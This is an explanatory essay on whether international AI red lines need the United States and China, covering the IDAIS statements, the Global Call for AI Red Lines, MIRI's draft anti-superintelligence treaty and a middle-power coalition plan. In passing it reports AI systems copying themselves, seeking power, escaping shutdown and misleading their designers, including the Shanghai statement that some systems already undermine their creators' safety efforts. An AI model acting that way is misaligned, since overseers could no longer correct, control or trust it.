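# Do AI red lines need the United States and China? The positions of AI safety advocates

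## What AI red lines are and what it means to need the leading powers

Campaigners and researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want governments to ban parts of it outright. Some want willing states to agree on rules first and bring in the rest later. Others think an agreement achieves little until it binds the United States and China, the leading powers in AI, because American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems.

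An AI red line is a specific use, behaviour or kind of development that states agree to prohibit under all circumstances. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, uses nearly the same definition, but covers only uses and behaviours. Under most AI regulation, companies must assess and reduce risks, whereas a red line prohibits something regardless of its benefits or any safeguards.

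### Limits on use, behaviour and development

A limit on use restricts what people may do with AI systems. The standard example is a ban on giving them the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Under such a ban, no commander may connect a model to the missiles, even if it could issue the order. In 2024, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to launch.

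A limit on behaviour constrains the design of the system, and the usual example is that no AI may copy itself without human authorisation. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, compares such limits to the safeguards that prevent reactor meltdowns. The developer has to show in advance that the system will stay within the limit, even when a user tells it not to. The essay acknowledges that developers probably cannot show this for many current language models. Some behaviours are also much easier to define than others. Self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes, but "power-seeking" is less clear, since it might include a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task.

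A limit on development forbids building a kind of system. Its main target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 more than 800 people signed a call to prohibit the development of ASI, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, lists among its open letters. *AI scientists, celebrities and global figures demand ban on superintelligence* (2025) reported that the signatories attached conditions for lifting the ban, so strictly speaking they asked for a moratorium. Limits on development sometimes overlap with limits on behaviour. One of the Global Call's examples of a behavioural line would prohibit developing systems that can significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and many researchers expect self-improvement to be the route to ASI.

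The kind of red line matters because each kind constrains different actors. Only nuclear-armed states can let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Any developer with a sufficiently capable model could let it replicate, and the number of such developers grows as the technology spreads. Few actors have enough chips and money to try to build ASI.

### Starting, taking effect and preventing the harm

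People who say that red lines "need US and China buy-in" may mean that the two countries must start an agreement, that they must join before it takes effect, or that it can prevent the harm only if it binds them.

Brazil, Canada and Kenya could draft a treaty against self-replicating AI without anyone's permission. They could also choose its entry-into-force threshold, the membership it must reach before its obligations apply. They could require any twenty ratifications, or they could require ratification by the United States and China specifically. With the lower threshold, the treaty might become law within a couple of years. But a laboratory in California or Hangzhou would remain free to train a system that copies itself, and the copies could run on servers anywhere, including Brazil. The treaty could therefore be drafted and take effect without either leading power and still fail to prevent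 self-replicating AI.

Naming the leading powers in the threshold for the treaty to take effect ensures that it covers them if it ever applies, but also gives each of them a veto. Leaving them out removes the veto, but the treaty then won't cover them if they don't join, unless its members have some leverage over non-parties (states that have not joined). Members may have such leverage, because a company's customers or suppliers can insist that it follow a rule its own government rejects.

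Which countries must accept a red line for it to work depends on what it forbids. If France promises to keep AI out of nuclear command, the risk from French weapons falls whatever other states do. But a French promise never to build ASI would hardly make the French safer if laboratories elsewhere carried on. Someone can therefore consistently think that one red line needs the leading powers and another doesn't.

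### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Much of the current thinking about red lines comes from meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023 two of China's best-known computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Yao and Bengio both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group has met five times and issued a statement each time.

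More than twenty scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. Only some of them signed the resulting statement, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement and lists its 19 signatories. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI. Five were professors at American universities, and most of the others came from Canada and Britain.

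The statement recommends "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy, but names no particular red line. These lines would serve more as triggers for shutting down a system than as prohibitions between states. The statement assigns responsibility to governments around the world, "especially of leading AI nations", without identifying those nations, and asks the international community for a coordination process.

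**Beijing, March 2024.** The second dialogue produced the list that later campaigns cite. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
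- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, 13 of them Chinese. The Chinese signatories included the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. The Americans were academics such as Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and no leading American AI company was represented. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, signed for the first time.

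The Beijing statement names no country. It asks "domestic regulators" to adopt "globally aligned requirements" and proposes a way to enforce them: "Access to global markets should be conditioned on domestic regulations meeting these global standards", with an international audit to decide who meets them. In this early form of leverage over non-parties, a state that refused the rules would find its AI companies shut out of other states' markets. The statement does not specify which states would restrict access. A large bloc of buyers could plausibly start without the United States or China, though it would give up the best models on sale and would have to expect retaliation.

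The third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that helped set up the dialogues. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) added no new prohibitions. It would require developers to demonstrate to their own national authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as Beijing's. It also proposed early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model might be close to crossing a line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but developers of models above them would have to provide a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

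The Venice text gives states more to do than its predecessors did, again without singling any out. National authorities should register models and prepare for emergencies, an international body should bring those authorities together, and in the longer term states should build a regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". Such a regime comes close to a limit on development. The signatories also asked states to treat AI safety as a cooperative field "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". This assumes rivals can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. They argue that trusted verification, or checking that others keep to an agreement, has let states make commitments in tense times before.

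IDAIS lists 31 people for Venice, 11 of whom worked in China or, like Fu Ying, had a background in Chinese policy. The American side now included Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. An official from Singapore's digital regulator also signed.

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, addressed deception. According to its statement, some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, identifies this as the main change from earlier statements, which had largely placed the risks in the future. The scientists also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", meaning things that no AI system may ever do, and for an international body to coordinate standards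 and verification. IDAIS's summary addresses this request to "the international community" and names no state.

IDAIS lists 32 signatories, about half of them Chinese. Two worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that plays a large part in Chinese safety testing and standards. Signatories from the United States included Russell, Bowman, Max Tegmark of MIT and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

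The fifth statement (London, April 2026) is the first of these texts to name the leading powers. It says that "leading AI jurisdictions have a particular responsibility for coordination", and that these include "the US and China in particular", along with others that have significant capabilities in developing, deploying or evaluating AI. Tsinghua AIR published the full text in a bilingual version (2026). The four founders signed it with other researchers, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

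The London statement contains no red lines in the strict sense. It addresses the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse to terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, and predicts that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It calls on governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and adds that the delays need not be permanent. So the dialogue that named the two countries asked them for something milder than the 2024 prohibitions.

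A responsibility to coordinate is also much weaker than a requirement that the United States and China join. None of the texts from London, Ditchley, Beijing and Venice makes their participation a condition for starting an agreement or bringing one into force. Bengio came closest to the stronger view after the Beijing meeting, when he said that "the leading countries in AI need to collaborate" to avoid catastrophe, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That remark is about what would prevent catastrophe and does not address which countries could start an agreement.

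### From scientists to governments

The dialogues show that experts from rival countries can agree on which dangers matter and write them into a common text. That counts against the idea that Chinese and Western specialists see the risks too differently to negotiate. But the people who agreed had chosen to attend a meeting about extreme risks, and none of them could make commitments on behalf of a state.

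Chinese officials did listen to the scientists. FAR.AI reports that senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement, though this is the organisers' own account. In 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo, but Concordia AI notes that the official record omits which risks they discussed. The Carnegie Endowment's history suggests that the early group of scientists also had a slower and perhaps more important influence, because their concerns contributed to the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other states' AI safety institutes. Official worry predates IDAIS. In July 2023, three months before Ditchley, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The remark is collected in *Promising Signals on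 AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a halt to the race towards ASI.

None of this is a commitment, and governments often want something else from AI diplomacy. A consultation before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, and only governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Officials and scientists clearly differ in the United States too. The US government backed the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, but declined to sign the 2026 edition after commenting on drafts, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a Substack essay that quotes him. Bengio called the refusal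 largely symbolic.

The red line that the two heads of state accepted, human control over nuclear weapons, is not one of the five Beijing lines. It is probably the easiest kind for a government to accept, since it restricts no company and requires neither military to give up anything it is known to want. The Beijing lines would restrict the products of the companies that both countries depend on for their position in AI. Scientists' agreement to those lines is poor evidence that governments will agree to them.

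### Other documents in the dispute

- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI for preventing ASI.
- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that argues for a worldwide halt.
- 22 September 2025: the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.
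- November 2025: MIRI's draft of an international agreement against the premature creation of ASI, with the United States and China at its centre.
- 2025: a proposed agreement among middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete at the frontier of AI alone.

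## The case that the United States and China must be founding members

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an ASI built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth, including its makers and the citizens of countries that had renounced it. A ban that leaves out one capable developer therefore protects nobody from that developer. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 13*, they conclude that humanity must "globally ban advanced AI development for a long period of time".

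The claim rests on how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a model rather than coding its goals, and nobody can reliably read or choose the goals that result. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes the owner's nationality and intentions irrelevant. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, another part of the supplement, they reject even an international project to build ASI, because at humanity's present level of knowledge "it doesn't matter who's in charge". Their objection would also apply to a laboratory run jointly by the United States and China.

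Yudkowsky had made the case earlier in a *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023). It called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower as training methods became more efficient. If the United States went first, it would have to convince China that it was not seeking an advantage. Yudkowsky urged governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

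### Why a halt by one country fails

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing to enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

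These figures are rough. They describe how long a follower needs to reach the current frontier, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far the frontier is from ASI. A follower might also slow down once it had no leader to copy. But even if the delay were longer, the runner-up could still keep going. In a post about states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI adds that in a partial halt "the most cautious and responsible actors slow down while the reckless race ahead".

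Much depends on how likely governments think extinction is. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They reply that the evidence points to near-certain death, and that leaders who understood this would have no reason to cheat. For sceptics, Scher and colleagues make the more modest argument that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. But a government that put the risk at 5% or 10% might either sign the agreement or take the gamble.

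### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask of other states

The supplement also includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which every party has the same basic duties. Each must forbid ASI development within its borders, put its large clusters of AI chips under inspection and "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to stop such development in states outside the treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, would declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

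The treaty gives other states a share of power. Its Executive Council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members from around the world. Most decisions, including whether to inspect a suspicious site, need only a majority, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. In their notes, Yudkowsky and Soares say a treaty could instead start with just those two countries and bring in the others later. They chose the wider version to show what controls could look like if leaders around the world recognised the danger.

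They also expect other countries to help deal with holdouts. Their example of a sufficiently intimidating alliance is the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, all making clear that they would treat an attempt to build ASI as a threat to their lives. Force would be the last step. In Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Soares likewise called on the United States, China and other countries to band together.

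### How MIRI's draft agreement works

MIRI's draft of November 2025 keeps most of the treaty's technical rules but puts the two leading powers in charge. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a bilateral agreement "to be later joined by other nations". The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so each has a veto. The council appoints the head of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day, and either member can overrule that body. The council can also amend the agreement without the consent of countries that join later. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that fewer decision-makers can respond faster and that it reflects where power already lies.

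None of the fifteen articles sets an entry-into-force threshold. The two countries are indispensable because the agreement has no governing body without them.

The main limits apply to training, the process that creates a model or changes it. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it:

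- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train without reporting or approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must hand over their code and data for review and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement bans training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
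- For models that predate the agreement, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

The ban would have covered many existing systems. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Under the approval rule, even a university in a third country such as Brazil would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to train a medium-sized model.

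To enforce the limits, the parties would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared facilities open to inspection. The agreement allows 120 days for this. Scher and colleagues' timetable is slower for small clusters. Authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years.

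Inspectors would then check how the chips were being used, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the work operators declared. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the chips would have to stay switched off. The agreement would also restrict research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, since better methods could otherwise achieve what the limits on computing prevent.

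The weak point is the challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice to a site where someone suspects cheating. It requires consensus on the council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards here. Each country would run its own intelligence effort with full access to the technical body's data, and whistleblowers would receive asylum. These measures would help expose a violation, but a founder under suspicion could still keep inspectors out. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty avoids that problem by using a majority vote, though either government would find that much harder to accept.

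Scher and colleagues do not expect the two countries to sign the full agreement at once, and sketch a hypothetical path towards it. The heads of state would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, including first-strike cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels, make yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems and give advance notice of major training runs. Next, they would negotiate binding limits and test verification together, and only then sign the full agreement. Other states would join along the way.

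A party could withdraw with twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the remaining parties could still act against it if it pursued ASI. These terms might be enforceable against a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States giving up its data centres at the request of a council whose only other member was China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

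### What sixteen chips can do

A simple calculation shows whom the limits need to bind. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision that the draft uses as its standard. Real training achieves only part of this, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Sixteen chips would then perform

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that speed they would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP. The limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times higher and would take about five years. Scher and colleagues assume a faster 8-bit format and 50% utilisation, which cuts the times to about a week and about two years. On either assumption, a cluster just small enough to escape registration could enter the monitored range within weeks but would take years to break the ban.

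Larger clusters are another matter. At 40% utilisation the times are:

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The largest data centres could break the ban within a working day, so an agreement that left out the countries with the most computing power would hardly limit anything. But a thousand chips could break it in a month. They cost around $30 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and governments outside the United States and China can afford. Promises from the two countries would therefore not be enough, and the agreement also needs a way to control everyone else's chips.

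### States that stay outside

MIRI does not require every state to join. It writes in its post that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", but it hopes for membership at least as wide as that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI can still insist on a worldwide halt because the coalition would stop states outside it from building ASI, whether or not they agreed.

The main tool is a default refusal by members to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties, whose existing chips would age. MIRI argues that the supply chain is narrow enough that almost no outsider could replace the lost supply. Non-parties might still rent chips in member states over the internet, but inspectors would monitor those chips too.

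Trade penalties would give states another reason to join. Members could ban imports of AI services from non-parties, partly to stop companies there from undercutting competitors that had to follow the rules. States that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring.

Under the do-not-assist rules, members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue the work could face arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

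If a non-party still pursued ASI, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on the project and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. The draft agreement permits military action as a last resort, on credible evidence. A state taking military action would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat ended. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action only afterwards, so one member could start an attack based on its own reading of the intelligence.

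Chip denial works only while training a dangerous model takes many chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. A model that once required 10²⁴ FLOP would then require about 1.2 × 10²², and the sixteen chips in the example could train it in a little over three weeks instead of five years.

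A poor and isolated state would probably not keep up that pace, since the trend comes from a rich, open field with abundant chips for experiments. MIRI concedes that progress elsewhere could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing, but expects this to take such a state many years. Sudden advances are harder to rule out. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing required by a factor of about seven.

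The coalition could respond by lowering the limits and registering smaller clusters, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find already, and a secret project on a new approach might need only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Chip denial therefore looks like a good way to delay a minor power by years, but not to stop it permanently. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for acting soon because a halt becomes harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper.

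Existing models pose a related problem. The draft focuses on training because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up ASI research much. Models have improved considerably since then, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling how people run them would require more invasive measures.

MIRI's plan for dealing with countries that don't join assumes that the United States and China are both members. MIRI is confident that outsiders could not make advanced chips if the coalition included "China, the U.S., and their close allies". It expects other countries to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. The plan would be much weaker if either country stayed out.

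The absence of the United States would do more damage than the absence of China, because the coalition would be trying to deny chips to the country whose companies design most of them. If China stayed out, the United States and its allies could still withhold most of the best chips. But China makes some of its own, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s. The table above gives an idea of what even 100,000 would allow.

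Escalation would be of little use against either country, since both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate against sanctions. In his *TIME* essay, Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear exchange in order to stop large training runs, but few governments are likely to. MIRI's methods for dealing with non-parties are plausible against a state that depends on others for its chips and its security, but neither the United States nor China depends on others for both.

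### Getting both to sign

If the agreement depends on both countries, they need a reason to accept it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) uses wartime alliances between enemies to suggest one. Britain and the United States fought Nazi Germany alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that an ASI would threaten the United States and China at least as seriously. It prefers this comparison to nuclear non-proliferation, which aims to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, because its agreement would deny ASI to the superpowers too.

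The examples show that deep mistrust need not prevent cooperation. But the allies faced armies that were already invading or threatening them, and none hoped to get rich from the enemy's advance. The United States and China are each developing the technology they would have to treat as the enemy, and many people in both countries expect it to bring wealth and military strength. MIRI admits that the threat is neither clear nor external in the way a hostile army is, and hopes it will become clearer in time. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

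A less demanding agreement might be easier to reach, but it might need just as many members. Governments could, for example, let developers continue above a computing threshold as long as they passed strict audits, and order a pause only if the risks became unacceptable. But a pause that applied to only one of the leading powers would let the other take the lead, just as a permanent halt would.

The danger of a single ASI is a reason to bind both countries before anyone can build one, but the case for having them sign first is more practical. MIRI wants them in early because they can attract other members, control access to chips and pay for monitoring when it is most expensive. It also thinks any agreement must accommodate their strategic interests, which is difficult if others have already settled the terms. These are good reasons for the two countries to write the rules of a worldwide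 halt, but weaker reasons for other states to wait, because a country without a frontier AI laboratory has no lead to lose by going first.

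## The case for starting with willing states

Countries with no lead in AI to lose could go first in two ways. They could agree on a prohibition among themselves and hope it becomes a norm that other governments find hard to ignore, which is the approach of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Or they could form a bloc and penalise anyone who works towards ASI, including the United States and China, as in the 2025 agreement among middle powers. The second approach would place a far greater burden on its members.

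### The Global Call

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the Global Call. They want governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) counted more than 200 signatories in the week of the launch, and the total has since passed 300. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and several of the Chinese scientists from IDAIS. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed as an organisation. The politicians who signed are mainly former leaders and serving legislators, who cannot commit their governments.

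The campaign's FAQ leaves it to talks between scientists and diplomats to define which red lines governments should adopt, but offers ten examples. Some, such as self-replication, also appear in the Beijing statement. Others concern mass surveillance, sexual images of children, chatbots that pose as human, and systems that nobody can shut down once they escape control.

Because the text is this broad, people with quite different worries can sign it, but it is hard to tell from a signature which ban the signatory would support. Critics have complained that almost any AI regulation, including a bad one, could count as a "red line" on these terms. A defender of the campaign replied that its examples are of particular risks, and that states can agree on a threshold where no natural one exists. Only some red lines depend on the leading powers, so until specific ones are chosen, it is also unclear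 whether those powers have to join.

The FAQ suggests several steps towards an agreement:

- A coalition of the willing would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China. Its members might come from the Hiroshima AI process, the G7's talks on rules for advanced AI.
- The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which lines are clear enough to verify.
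- States would endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026.
- The UN's dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, would consult scientists, companies and civil society, and record the resulting lines in an outcome document.
- By the end of the year, states would either propose a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or issue a joint ministerial statement that opened talks on a binding treaty.

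Neither leading power could block the last step, since no state has a veto in the General Assembly and any group of ministers can issue a statement. But even if everything went to plan, treaty negotiations would only be starting at the end of 2026, which is much less than the operational, enforceable agreement the Call demands by then.

The organisers want the leading powers to join eventually. Their stated goal is a "universally adopted international framework", and they worry that companies would otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. They cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons as evidence that middle powers can write binding rules when the largest military powers refuse to take part.

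The signatories have not necessarily endorsed this route. The FAQ begins with a warning that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. In their endorsements, Russell writes that it is imperative for "world powers" to act decisively, and Yi Zeng writes that "it takes the World". Both statements are compatible with starting with willing states, but neither recommends it.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that any of this can influence American companies. Leicht argues that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and that no US government will let other countries dictate what it does on AI. According to Leicht, supporters of red lines reply that governments will need a text to work from once voters and leaders start to care about the danger, and that it helps to have one ready. Leicht thinks the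 effort also does harm, because it lets opponents in Washington dismiss AI safety as a European import.

The supporters' answer is reasonable for a campaign that requires little of governments. But it depends on leaders having time to act after they become alarmed, and until they act, a norm does nothing to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

### The middle-power agreement

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, published the middle-power agreement in 2025. It argues that countries outside the race are in a worse position than they realise. None of them can build ASI first or make a superpower stop. Their default is to ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The bet also fails if the winner loses control of its AI. The paper concludes that middle powers should band together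 to deter everyone from building ASI, without waiting for either superpower to cooperate.

Members would submit to a verification framework such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement. The new part is a set of measures to push everyone else into that framework:

- **Trade restrictions.** Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
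- **Escalating penalties.** If a state carried on with dangerous AI research outside the framework, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Self-defence.** Members would declare that the most dangerous research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would entitle them to use force.

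The agreement would set out in advance which research triggers which penalty, so outsiders would know what to expect. All members would impose the penalties together, so a government that wanted to retaliate would have to confront the whole bloc, and no member would face retaliation alone.

The claim of self-defence is legally weak. The UN Charter recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs", and states have long disagreed about whether it covers imminent attacks. Training a model is further still from an armed attack, and a declaration by the coalition would not bind states outside it. The authors acknowledge that their measures depart from established custom. They argue that rivals with nuclear weapons can deter each other indefinitely, whereas a country that automated AI research would keep pulling further ahead until nobody could deter it.

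MIRI's draft also allows force as a last resort, but the targets would mostly be smaller states that defied both superpowers. The most likely targets under the middle-power agreement are the superpowers, which have nuclear weapons.

### Who could bring it into force

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, they would have no obligations under it, and others would have little reason to retaliate against them. Each signature would still show other governments that they would not be acting alone if they joined.

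The European Union and India could just about do it by themselves, using the IMF's October 2025 estimates of GDP and the UN's population figures for 2025:

| | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $21.1 trillion | 18.0% | 450 million | 5.5% |
| India | $4.1 trillion | 3.5% | 1.46 billion | 17.8% |
| Together | $25.2 trillion | 21.5% | 1.91 billion | 23.3% |

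The margin on GDP is thin. Without France, whose economy is worth about $3.4 trillion, the total would fall to 18.6%.

A club of rich countries would find the population threshold harder to meet than the GDP threshold. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30% of world GDP but 9% of the population. Without India, they would still fall short if they added Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, though adding Brazil as well would be enough. The plan can therefore start without the United States and China, but it would be very difficult to start without India.

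The bloc's leverage would depend on what its members sell to the leading powers and how easily those powers could buy it elsewhere. GDP and population do not measure either of these, so the bloc could pass the thresholds and still have little leverage.

### Why the leading powers might join

The authors expect membership to grow because each new member would leave non-members with one fewer supplier and one fewer market for their AI services, making it more expensive to stay out. Eventually the United States and China would each have to consider the possibility of the other joining, and neither would want to be the last one outside. If China joined, the United States would face a coalition that included its main rival and most of its trading partners, and China would face the same if the United States joined.

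*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a superpower might stop out of self-interest. The paper uses game theory to model the choice between racing and a moratorium. In the model, a moratorium becomes possible when a government expects to lose more from an uncontrolled ASI than it would gain from geopolitical supremacy. The paper finds that the possibility of a moratorium is currently limited, with some signs of change.

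Some invented numbers illustrate what a coalition could add. Suppose a government values a permanent lead over its rivals at 100 and thinks that racing gives it a 10% chance of getting one. Racing is then worth 10, so an embargo that imposes a loss of 15 is enough to stop it. If progress in its laboratories raises the chance to 50%, racing is worth 50 and the same embargo fails. Now suppose the government also sees a 20% chance of a disaster that it values at minus 200. The expected loss of 40 is not enough to stop it, but the embargo raises the total loss to 55, which is. So sanctions work best on a government that is already fairly worried about disaster, or one that does not yet expect to win.

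The authors say the plan weakens as ASI gets closer. If the coalition forms early, diplomacy and trade may be enough to persuade a superpower. Once a superpower believes ASI is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation might not change its mind. The authors say "more extreme measures" might then be necessary.

In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors said it would be surprising if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use its penalties. The author hoped that economic measures would at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers built up a military deterrent. This fallback is bleak, because the coalition would be threatening force against a nuclear-armed state just when that state had most to gain by ignoring the threat.

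### Picking off the members

The most serious practical objection is that Washington could pressure the coalition's members one at a time, with threats over trade or security and an offer of relief to whichever defected first. Sharing the costs of retaliation is little help against a government that makes separate deals.

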